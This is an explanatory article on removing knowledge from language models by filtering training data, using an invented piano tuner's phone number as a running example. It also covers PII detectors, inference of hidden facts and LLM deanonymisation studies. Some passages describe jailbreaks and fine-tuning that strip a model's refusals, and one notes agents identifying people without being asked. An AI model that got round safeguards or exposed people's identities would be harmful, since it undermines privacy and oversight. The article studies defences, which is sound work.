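# Leaving data out of training to remove capabilities from language models, and how far this makes them safe

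## How a language model comes to know things, and where knowledge can be kept out

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, called the corpus, and most of what it can produce about chemistry, football or a particular person comes from that writing. One way to keep knowledge out of a model is therefore to remove the relevant material from the corpus before training, which researchers call data filtering or exclusion. The material can range from a single telephone number to the part of biology relevant to weapons. Developers can also intervene during training, after it, or when the model is answering. How well any of these methods works depends on how a model stores what it has learned.

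OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes an early published case of filtering, in which the company removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures used to train its image generator. Staff trained classifiers, small models that sort items into categories, starting from a few hundred positive and negative examples per category. They set the classifiers to remove too much rather than too little, because teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. They also reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man", and OpenAI corrected this skew by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. To test the effect of filtering, the company trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with identical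 settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company extended the same filters for the next version. Text filtering seems to have lagged behind, at least for personal details. Stanford HAI's *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022) reports that in August 2022 the researchers Peter Henderson and Mark Krass looked through the datasets then in use and found none that anyone had explicitly filtered for sensitive personal information.

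### From text to weights

Language models learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). When a model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its many small processing units. These strengths are called weights, and they contain whatever the model knows.

A language model makes a mistake when it predicts the next token badly. A token is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a web page in the training data reads "Ruth Ellery, piano tuner, Harnley. Telephone 01632 960147". (Ellery, Harnley and the number are invented, and for simplicity each digit counts as one token.) The training program gives the model the line up to "Telephone", and the model returns a probability for every possible next token. The actual next token is 0, so the program adjusts the weights slightly to make 0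 more probable there, then moves on to the next digit. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

The model gains two kinds of knowledge in this way. Many other pages give Harnley numbers that start with 01632, so the weights come to hold the general pattern that a Harnley number is those five digits followed by six more. Ellery's last six digits follow no pattern, so the model can get them right only by storing them, and it becomes more likely to do so the more often the line appears. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes the finished model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which keeps some passages exactly or nearly exactly and only broad patterns from others.

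There is a way to put a number on the difference. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model which completes "What is 2 to the power of 100?" correctly may have stored the answer or may have done the sum, and the output alone doesn't settle which. Their measure asks how much shorter a passage becomes when someone compresses it with the help of the trained model, over and above the help that a reference model of general language would give. Where the trained model does better than the reference, this comes to:

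memorisation of *x*, in bits = log₂ *p*(*x* | trained model) − log₂ *p*(*x* | reference model)

A reference model that was not trained on Ellery's phone number gives each of the last six digits a probability of one in ten, so the six-digit string has a probability of one in a million, or about 20 bits. If the trained model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9, the string has a probability of about 0.53, or just under one bit. The trained model has therefore memorised roughly 19 bits about Ruth Ellery. The area code adds almost nothing, because both models can predict it.

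Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and estimated that models of the GPT type can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. By that figure, those 19 bits for one telephone number use the capacity of five or six weights, though this is an average over the whole model and nobody could identify the particular weights. The paper also mentions a model with 8 billion weights and a training set of about 7 terabytes. If the estimate carries over to that size, the weights can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of the text. The model can therefore retain only patterns from most pages, and Morris and colleagues found that memorisation of particular samples falls off once the data exceed the model's capacity.

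This is an average, though, and a model may still memorize a particular person's details. Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would continue the words "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg..." with a real person's full name, telephone number, email address and street address. Memorization is more likely when the text is repeated in the training data, even if the copies aren't identical. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work in which models memorized text by combining passages that only partly overlap. If three business directories print Ellery's number with different spacing, deleting her own web page may not stop a model from memorizing the number.

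### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the corpus token by token. The resulting model can continue text but is not much of an assistant. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers so that the model gives them more often. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. The developer or anyone else with the weights can do it.

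These stages all change the same weights, so any of them can add knowledge. Filtering the pretraining corpus does not remove a telephone number that appears in a post-training conversation. This gap matters more than it used to because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, filtered both the 500 billion tokens of main pretraining and the 50 billion tokens of a final phase.

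### Four places to act on one telephone number

Suppose that Ellery has asked a developer to keep her phone number out of its model. The earliest place to remove it is the training corpus. The simple method is a program that searches the text for strings shaped like phone numbers and deletes them or replaces them with a placeholder. OpenAI has also released Privacy Filter, a small model that labels personal details in text, with the stated aim that models should "learn about the world, not about private individuals". If filtering catches every copy, training never pushes the weights towards 960147, and the model's chance of producing it stays at one in a million.

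The model has still learned what a Harnley number looks like, however, so if someone asks for Ellery's it may make one up, and the invented number can belong to somebody else. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls and messages between August and October 2026 from people who wanted an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop or a clinic. Google's Gemini Flash had given out his number in most of the cases he could trace, and ChatGPT in one. Experts disagree about the cause, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026). The safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks the number may have appeared on business pages in the training data. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo suggests that the models may have generated it without such a source, since they don't produce digits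 quite at random and some combinations recur. Google also called it a possible hallucination. If Hernández-Orallo is right, filtering the training data would not have prevented the calls, because the engineer's number was not in it.

A developer can instead leave the page in the corpus and change how the model learns from it. *Apertus* (2025) trained a family of open Swiss models with Goldfish Loss, a technique that leaves some tokens out when calculating the model's errors. The model still reads those tokens, but training never corrects its guesses about them, so it can't memorise a long passage word for word. The team planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the corpus, some of them 128 times, and neither of the two models it tested showed any sign of having memorised them, even when given up to 5,000 tokens of lead-in. That is a strong result for books, but the method may not protect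 Ellery as well. If it skips one of her six digits, the model can still learn the other five, and a determined caller needs at most ten tries to find the missing one.

If the number is in the weights after training, the developer can train the model further, either to make it decline requests for private numbers or to remove this number from it (unlearning). Training the model to decline makes it more likely to refuse such requests, but the number can remain in the weights.

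The last place to block knowledge is the output. A separate program checks each answer before it reaches the user and stops any that contains 01632 960147, while the model's weights stay the same. ChatGPT had a rule like this for certain people's names, which the public noticed in late 2024 when "David Mayer" made the chatbot stop mid-answer with an error. Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the consumer apps. Programmers who used OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for other software, could still get the names.

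Press coverage of that episode called the block "hard-coded". Benj Edwards's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes a hard-coded filter on the model's output, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* says OpenAI hardcoded ChatGPT to break on certain names. But the word could equally describe a rule that strips every telephone number from the training corpus, since a person writes that in code too. Both rules are outside the model, which consists of learned weights, but removing them has different effects. By the time Techdirt published, OpenAI had lifted the block on David Mayer, and the name worked again at once. Deleting a corpus rule after training doesn't change the existing model, which would still have to learn the numbers from somewhere. So when a developer says it has "hard-coded" a model not to give out numbers, the model may or may not have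 them.

### Not knowing and declining

A model that never learned Ellery's number and one that learned it but refuses to give it may both reply that they can't provide it. If someone gets round the refusal, for example with a jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat a model's safety training), the model that learned the number may give it, while the other can only guess. EleutherAI similarly argues that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be of much help with weapons if it never learned about them.

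Someone who has the weights can check more directly, by feeding in "Ruth Ellery, piano tuner, Harnley. Telephone 01632" and reading the probability the model assigns to the six digits that complete her number. A probability near one half means that the model has the number, regardless of its answers in conversation, while one near one in a million suggests that it doesn't, at least not in a form this prompt can retrieve.

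It is harder to tell from outside what a model has learned. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes what happened when the journalist Matt Novak asked several chatbots for his own phone number in May 2026. Claude, Grok and Perplexity refused, even when pressed. Gemini also refused, but it named him when he typed in a number he gives out freely and asked whose it was, so its refusal evidently covered only one direction of the question. None of these responses shows what was in the models' weights. ChatGPT did supply a real number, some years out of date. Novak thinks it came from a PDF of a public-records request he had made in 2016, which the chatbot seems to have found by searching. If so, the number may never have been in the model's weights.

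### How the information comes back

A model can still use information that its developer kept out of the weights. A user can paste the information into the prompt or attach a document containing it, a search tool can fetch it, or someone can fine-tune the model on it.

Leaving data out of training does little to stop a model from using information in its prompt. EleutherAI tested this with questions drawn from the summaries of biology papers. Models trained on a filtered corpus scored close to chance when given only the question, but nearly as well as an unfiltered model when the prompt included the summary. They could still read and reason about biology in general, which was most of what the task required once they had the summary.

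Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, which takes data on the subject, or it can wear away a refusal, which may take no such data. If a model has learned Ellery's number but refuses to give it, someone can try to train away the refusal without knowing any of the digits. But if the number was never in the weights, that person would have to supply it, and so would already have it. The protection is weaker for a whole field of knowledge, because an attacker can collect published papers without understanding them and fine-tune the model on them. Filtering still gives some protection, since EleutherAI's filtered models regained only part of what they lacked after fine-tuning on such papers and remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered one.

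Who can use these routes depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers. Users can type what they like into the prompt, but the developer decides whether the model has a search tool and what the tool may return, whether to offer fine-tuning and on what data, and which checks to run on the answers. The developer can change any of this as soon as a problem is found. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could leave sensitive biology out of the weights and supply it through the prompt instead, from a database that only trusted users' sessions can consult.

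The developer loses that control after releasing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. People can run the model without the output filter, connect it to their own search engine and fine-tune it, and the developer can't recall the copies. The only safeguards left are those built into the weights, so the work done before and during training matters more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls the filtering of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". This only compares filtering with other safeguards, most of which are easy to remove, so filtering could still be undone.

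The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises developers to closely examine, before building a model, the choices they can't revise once the weights are public. It recommends estimating a "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed, and cites evidence that the gap widens as models grow. Leaving Ellery's number out of the training data doesn't add to this gap, but training the model to refuse to give it out does, because anyone who removes the refusal can still get the number.

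## Choosing a target that can be removed

Excluding text from training removes knowledge only to the extent that the model can't reconstruct it from the text that remains. Ruth Ellery's telephone number is one of the easier things to keep out of a model, because no other text in the corpus implies it. Her home town is harder to keep out. Even if a developer deletes every page that states it, a model may still work it out from a customer's remark about the bridge that made her late.

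By that standard, possible targets fall into four kinds. Arbitrary strings, such as gift-card codes, random passwords and telephone numbers, can't be inferred from anything else. Facts about a person, such as her town, age or income, tend to leave traces in other things that she and her neighbours write. A field of knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons, overlaps with neighbouring fields, and the people who discovered it worked it out without a textbook. A general skill, such as persuasion or programming, isn't confined to a particular set of documents that a developer could delete, and a harmful skill can develop from harmless material, as hacking does from general coding data. Exclusion works best on strings and worst on skills, and most of the disagreement is about personal facts and fields of knowledge.

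### Codes and telephone numbers

Suppose a retailer issues gift cards with 16 random characters, each drawn from 32 symbols. Each character carries 5 bits, so a code carries 80 bits, and there are 2⁸⁰ possible codes, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Trying them all at a billion codes a second would take about 38 million years. Even if the retailer has 100 million live cards, a random guess matches one of them about once in 12 quadrillion tries. A model trained without a particular code therefore has almost no chance of producing it, and better reasoning doesn't help, because the characters are random.

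This depends on the code being random and on the filter catching all of it. If a retailer numbers its cards in sequence, the rest can be worked out from a few examples. If a web page shows the first 12 characters and hides the last four, about a million possibilities remain (32⁴), about as many as for the six digits of Ellery's number. Passwords that people make up are often weaker still. For example, a model could guess "Harnley1987" without having seen it.

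Telephone numbers differ from gift-card codes because many of the possible numbers are in use. After the area code, a US number has seven digits, the first of which runs from 2 to 9, so a known area code leaves about 8 million possibilities, or 23 bits. The chance that a made-up number belongs to one particular person is about one in 8 million. But if half of the possible numbers are in use, about half of the numbers that a model makes up in the right format will belong to somebody. A working telephone number in an answer is therefore very weak evidence that the number was in the model's training data or prompt, whereas a working gift-card code is close to proof that the code was.

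The Spanish engineer kept getting calls meant for shops and clinics. A model could easily have invented a number that happened to be real, but it is much less likely to have produced the same man's number repeatedly if it chose digits uniformly. Invented numbers would therefore explain the calls only if the model favored some digits over others, as Hernández-Orallo described. Filtering could even lead to a few more invented numbers, if a model that would have recalled a clinic's number correctly now makes one up.

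Leaving out numbers and codes also removes only those items, not any ability. In one common fraud, a caller pretends to be from the tax office and tells the victim to buy gift cards and read out the codes. A model that has never seen a gift-card code can still write that script, and it can make the call if someone connects it to a telephone service. The victim supplies the codes, and the phone numbers come from a directory or a list bought from a data broker. Similarly, a model with no card numbers in its weights can complete a purchase with card details that a user pastes in. This kind of exclusion therefore protects people by preventing the model from leaking their numbers and codes from the corpus, but a developer worried about fraud needs some other measure.

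### Facts that no document states

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can learn a fact that no training document states. The concern was that a developer who filters out every statement of a dangerous fact may leave hints to it scattered through other documents. Treutlein and colleagues gave five large cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction from a labelled city to a known one such as Sydney.

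One distance only places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, so locating it takes several. The team used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single statement would narrow down the location much, and added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. Then they asked the model which city City 50337 was. The prompt included none of the distance statements, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned models. It could also answer questions that depended on knowing the city. When asked about typical food, it gave the right dish a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

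Other tasks in the same study spread the evidence more thinly. In one, the model saw only single flips of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Yet from the probabilities the models gave, the team could tell which coin each had trained on for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4. In another task, models saw pairs of inputs and outputs and could often write down the rule behind them, even an unusual one such as *x* + 883. They did badly, though still better than chance, when two rules were mixed without labels. GPT-3.5 did worse on all of these tasks when the team put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, which suggests that the models had drawn the inference during training and not when answering.

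These experiments were easier than inferring a hidden fact from a real corpus in two ways. Every training example gave evidence about the hidden fact, whereas in a real corpus the hints are scattered among billions of irrelevant pages. GPT-3.5 had also already learned about Paris in training, so it only had to attach a new label to a familiar place, which is a smaller step than inferring something missing from its weights altogether. The tasks with coins and unusual rules come closer to that larger step, but they are very simple. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of the time could do this with anything dangerous. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both models are now far behind the best, so their limits in 2024 are a poor guide to the limits of current models.

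Later studies have found other ways for models to learn more than their training text states. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces this line of work back to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, in which a model that had read that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German answered in German when addressed as Pangolin. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies the reverse inference, from examples of behaviour to an explanation, and finds that models draw on facts from earlier in training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a model trained to answer with nineteenth-century names for birds began to act in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

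A filter that classifies documents one at a time would keep every distance to City 50337, because none of them would look like a statement about Paris.

### Personal details

A model may not need to have learned anything about a person to infer facts about her. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, sex, income, location and place of birth. They gave each person's comments to nine models and asked them to guess these attributes. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 86% for location and about 63% for income.

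The clues were often small. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The team checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found no sign of it beyond a few common quotations and web addresses. The models were combining general knowledge, such as where people make hook turns, with text in the prompt, so removing those Reddit profiles from the corpus would leave the result much the same.

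Deleting the obvious details from the text gave only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymising tool that blanked out the places, names, dates, ages and organisations it detected, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool was most useful where people had stated the fact outright. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the labels that the human annotators had found easiest, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, because slang and local habits still gave the answer away. A developer who runs a similar tool over a training corpus should expect it to remove statements like "I live in Harnley" but miss indirect clues, such as a mention of a local bridge.

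Since then, researchers have gone from guessing people's attributes to naming them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. They then gave summaries of the users' posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. As the researchers say, people who link their real names are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide, so 67% is likely too high for the average anonymous account. In a second test, on partly redacted interviews with scientists, the agent identified 9 of 33. That rate is also likely too high for the average interview, because the team had picked those 33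 out of 125 for mentioning past research, which gave the agent something to look up.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) revisits a famous case in which researchers identified Netflix customers from supposedly anonymous film ratings. When given the fewest ratings, AI agents identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for the older matching method. In separate tests, agents sometimes linked a profile to a real person without being asked.

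Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, but that the cost has changed. A developer choosing a target therefore needs to treat Ellery's number and her town differently, although both are personal details. If the number appears only in the pages that the developer deletes, the model can't recover it. But any capable model that reads enough of her writing can infer her town, her age and perhaps her income.

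### Rebuilding a science from first principles

The same worry applies on a larger scale to whole fields of knowledge. Scientists discovered everything in a weapons-biology textbook without having the textbook, and a model that reasons well and understands the surrounding biology and chemistry might be able to do the same. If so, filtering would work only on models that don't reason very well, and would gradually fail as models improved. A developer couldn't easily remove the ability to rediscover this knowledge, because a model uses the same reasoning to find a drug target or debug an experiment.

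The usual reply is that working something out is much harder than remembering it. Zahavy (2026) makes a philosophical version of this argument in *LLMs can't jump*. He distinguishes abduction, which comes up with a new explanation, from deduction, which draws consequences from premises, and induction, which finds a general rule in many cases. His test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He argues that Einstein had too little data to reach the theory by induction, and that nobody can deduce premises, so Einstein had to make a leap. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly prove the theorems if given Einstein's assumptions, but considers it "structurally incapable" of arriving at those assumptions.

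There is some experimental support for this. Several groups have trained "vintage" models only on text from before a certain date, to see whether they reach later discoveries. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting in *Nature*, describes one called Machina Mirabilis, whose training data stopped at 1900. When its maker described the photoelectric effect to it, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is not far from the idea of the photon. But it mostly failed, imitating the sound of old physics without following the connections. In another experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model data from many simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model made up a different wrong law of gravity for each system.

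Theory also gives reason to expect that rebuilding a missing result will take a lot of work. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for judging how much a sample has missed. If 100 out of 1,000 observations are of things seen only once, the chance that the next observation is something new is about 100/1,000, or 10%. A discovery is absent from the training data, so it has to come from this unseen part. The paper describes a fairly narrow frontier of promising conjectures with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, and shows that even the frontier doesn't cleanly separate discoveries from hallucinations. A model that tries to rebuild a missing result will therefore produce wrong versions along with any right one, and someone has to check which is right. A computer can often do this in mathematics,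 but in biology it may require laboratory work.

The kind of knowledge removed also matters. A good reasoner might recover a missing principle from related ones. For a measurement, such as the temperature at which a certain yeast grows best, theory may narrow the range, but someone still has to run the experiment. Protein models seem to show this. Their developers excluded some viral families from the training data, and the models needed data from those families before they could handle them well.

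The vintage models don't settle whether a model could rebuild a filtered result, because a date cut-off removes far more than a filter does. A model trained only on text up to 1900 lacks relativity and everything that came after it. A model trained on a filtered corpus still has the neighbouring science, the later work that builds on the missing result and, often, the knowledge that the result is possible. A dangerous result also doesn't have to be a revolution in physics. Many useful ones combine known steps, and models are getting good at that. Zhang reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress, though he added that it drew together ideas already in the literature. Rebuilding a filtered result would mostly take the same kind of work, so Zahavy's argument is less reassuring here than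 it seems.

A better test would remove a known result and ask a model to find it again. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making a model unlearn the result and all the knowledge that directly supports it, then testing whether the model can derive it from the axioms and tools it has left. Success would be evidence of reconstruction only if the unlearning had worked, because the model could also succeed by using traces of the result left in its weights. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues use an easier method, restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's terms. But the original result is still in the weights, so the model may recognise it despite the new wording.

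Training without the result from the start avoids both problems if the filter is good enough, but making such a filter is difficult even with a simple date cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights trained on text from before 1931. According to Zhang, the team found that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents carry wrong dates and scanning mixes in newer text.

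A developer could settle the argument about filtering by training models of several sizes on data that omits a harmless result but keeps related ones, as a real filter would. Each model would then try to work out the result without a search tool. If the larger models need less and less time and help, the first-principles argument is right and filtering protects only for a while. If they keep getting stuck at the same measurements, filtering should protect for longer in fields that depend on measurement.

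### What to ask before choosing

To estimate roughly how easily a model could infer a missing item, a developer can train a small model without that item and measure the probability it assigns to the right answer. If it assigns Ellery's town a probability of one half, deleting the pages that name the town provides one bit of protection. Deleting a random gift-card code provides 80 bits. A large model may be able to infer things that a small one can't, so a low probability is less reassuring for a field of science than for a code.

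A model may also be able to find the item online. Ellery's number is on her own website, so a chatbot with a search tool can find it even if it was left out of training, much as ChatGPT seems to have found Novak's old number in a PDF. Leaving the number out still helps with a model that has no search tool, and it helps more if Ellery later takes the page down. When the target is a field of knowledge, the papers may be easy to find but hard to use. The value of exclusion then depends on how much of the hard work the model can do for the user once the papers are in its prompt.

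The choice of target also determines which legitimate uses the developer gives up. Nobody needs a model to recite gift-card codes. But a filter that deletes all telephone numbers also deletes those of crisis lines and hospital switchboards, so the developer would have to keep a list of exceptions or have the model look them up. Leaving out a part of biology affects students, doctors and vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Removing a general skill usually sacrifices too much legitimate use. For example, if a developer removed all code to prevent hacking, the model couldn't program.

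## Removing telephone numbers, codes and personal details from the corpus

Removing Ruth Ellery's telephone number from a corpus takes several steps, and copies can survive each one. In a short overview of its privacy practices, OpenAI (2025) says it first leaves out whole sources, such as sites that compile personal data, then removes duplicate content, and finally runs a tool that finds and masks remaining personal details. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what the tool should look for, and check afterwards how much it missed.

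### Deciding which numbers are private

A developer can try to remove only private telephone numbers, rather than every number, including crisis lines. OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to do this. In the model card for the released version, OpenAI (2026) defines eight categories, including names, email addresses, account numbers, secrets such as passwords, and phone numbers "associated with a private person". It isn't obvious whether Ellery's number belongs in the last of these, because she is a private person but put it on a business page so that strangers would ring it.

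A detector that recognises telephone numbers perfectly would still need a way to determine which ones to remove. *ReCoPII* (2026), a dataset for training and testing such tools, marks 1,035 telephone numbers for masking and 1,851 for keeping. It marks 2,667 names for masking and 58 for keeping. These proportions come from constructed documents rather than the web at large, but they show that context matters much more for telephone numbers than for names.

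A developer can also choose a sensible rule for what to remove and then find that its detector can't apply the rule accurately. *StarCoder* (2023), which documents an open model for writing code, describes how 1,399 paid workers labelled personal details in 12,000 files. They separated confidential details from made-up examples and from names that programmers had voluntarily put in licence headers. The team trained a detector on these labels, but it told the groups apart so poorly that the team gave up on the distinction.

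### Written patterns and checksums

The detector that takes the least computing is a regular expression, or regex, a written pattern that a program compares with the text. *mOSCAR* (2024), an open multilingual corpus, used a regex for telephone numbers that matches an optional plus sign and then at least five digits, with spaces, hyphens or full stops allowed at certain points. It matches the telephone number 01632 960147, but also the date 2024-06-15. *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, uses a regex that accepts only the international format, so it would find +441632960147 but not 01632 960147, the same number as Ellery prints it.

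Payment card numbers should be easier, because the last digit is a check on the others. The program doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30, so it passes, and changing any one digit makes it fail. But a random string of 16 digits passes one time in ten. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stricter check, which a random string passes about once in 97 tries.

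Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, ran two detectors of personal details over C4, a corpus of 365 million web documents, and the Pile, another widely used corpus. One detector was a plain set of patterns and the other was Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns with a trained model. They then checked 200 of each detector's matches in C4 for each type of detail. Presidio's IBAN matches were correct 98.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the patterns, which did not include a checksum test. For telephone numbers the figures were 95.5% and 67.5%. Both did badly on payment cards, at 2.5% and 0.5%, mostly because the web is full of other long numbers, such as book and part numbers.

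Plain patterns do even worse on technical text. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) found in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* that the patterns from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) were almost never right about telephone numbers in the Pile, which contains a lot of code and scientific writing. They wrote stricter rules for US and Canadian numbers, which reject impossible area codes, placeholders such as 123-456-7890 and anything near a mention of a part number or ISBN. For numbers without a country code, the new rules produced about 1.28 million matches, of which the researchers estimate 278,000 were real. A typical false match is the line of code MAXINT=2147483647, because the number starts with 214, a Dallas area code.

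False matches can lead a team to stop searching for personal details. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus of minority languages, leaves telephone numbers in because the search patterns for them also match too much other text. *Apertus* removes personal details from its web text but, for the same reason, not from its mathematics and code, where any real telephone numbers remain.

Gift-card codes are even harder to detect, because retailers choose their own formats and the codes share no common checksum. A pattern for 16 capital letters and digits would also match software keys and order numbers. mOSCAR's pattern for passport numbers, which accepts any six to fifteen capital letters or digits, matches the word HARNLEY. Names have no set format. In a test with 100 documents, *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) found that written rules caught every telephone number, every email address and the name of each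 document's main subject, which the program already had. The rules missed all 100 names of other people.

### Trained recognisers and language models

To find names, a developer needs a detector that takes account of the surrounding words, such as an entity recogniser, a small model trained on text in which people have marked names, addresses and other details. StarCoder's recogniser found 97% of the names in its test files, and 86% of its matches were real names. It also found 81% of keys, the credentials that let one program use another, compared with 49% for patterns. Of the recogniser's matches for keys, 62% were real, compared with fewer than 4% of the patterns' matches. But a recogniser can find only the kinds of detail labelled in its training text, and StarCoder's had no category for telephone numbers or payment cards.

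Privacy Filter is a language model that OpenAI converted into a classifier. It labels every token in a passage, using the words before and after it. On a large synthetic benchmark, it found 98% of the personal details, measured by token, and 94% of what it flagged was personal. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version internally, so its own results may be better than the released model's.

The model card also reports tests on harder cases, in which Privacy Filter recognised a telephone number on its own only 32% of the time. It recognised 92% of numbers when a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came first, and 57% when the phrase came after. Ellery's web page, which has the word "Telephone" in front of her number, is close to the best case, and a spreadsheet column of bare numbers is close to the worst. The filter also had difficulty with unusual spacing and digits spelled out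 as words, and it found about 96% of details in English but only 72% in Turkish, even with a helpful phrase in front.

Outside tests give lower scores. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 records in 25 languages, using a score that counts both misses and false matches, with 1 as perfect. Presidio scored 0.20, Privacy Filter 0.51, and two general-purpose language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.60 and 0.64. The biggest gap was on partial details, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of a number. Presidio found 2% of these and Claude 84%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Privacy Filter, because the researchers had to map its eight categories onto their 51.

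*GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which introduces a competing tool, found that only about a quarter of what Privacy Filter flagged in legal and medical text was correct, and that it missed about a third of the personal details. OpenAI reports a similar problem on a dataset of legal questions and medical consultations, where 41% of what the filter flagged was correct. According to OpenAI, the dataset treats only the details of the person asking as private, so correctly flagging anyone else's name counts as an error. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised both the share of flags that were correct and the share of personal details found to about 96%, so much of the apparent error was a disagreement about what to remove.

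The large language models were the most accurate detectors in these tests, but they need the most compute. In *Redacting Personal Data*, patterns took about 0.2 milliseconds per document and Presidio about 38. At those speeds, a single process would take about 20 hours to search C4 with patterns and more than five months with Presidio. A large language model would take far longer. Whether model-based tools are feasible for whole corpora depends on how much compute a developer has. Subramani and colleagues call them infeasibly slow, but StarCoder's team used 800 GPU-hours to run its recogniser over 815 gigabytes, and OpenAI runs its filter on training data.

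### Deleting, masking or replacing

Once the detector finds an item, the developer can delete it, replace it or drop the whole document. *PrivacyMind* (2023) gives the example "Alan Gates visited Crescent Vale Medical Center for Hemophilia treatment". Deleting the name leaves a sentence without a subject, and a model trained on many such sentences may write them too. Replacing the name with a marker that means "name" keeps the sentence grammatical.

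If the developer masks Ellery's number, her page still lists her as a piano tuner in Harnley, with a marker after the word "Telephone". The model learns her trade, her town and that a telephone number belongs in that place, but the digits never appear in training. It may also become slightly less likely to invent a number, because it has seen the marker in place of digits. If the developer drops the page, the model learns none of this from it, and if no other page mentions her, it never learns that she exists. Masking is therefore enough to protect a number or a code, but not a fact that the model can infer, such as her town.

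Some developers use a realistic substitute instead of a marker, which keeps the text looking natural. *SantaCoder* (2023) replaces each email address with five random characters at example.com, a domain that nobody can register. GlotCC uses fixed example email addresses, and replaces IP addresses with one of six that didn't respond when the team built the corpus. A made-up telephone number could belong to somebody, and CIDR avoids this by using a row of zeros. StarCoder numbers the participants in programmers' discussions, so that the text still shows who is answering whom.

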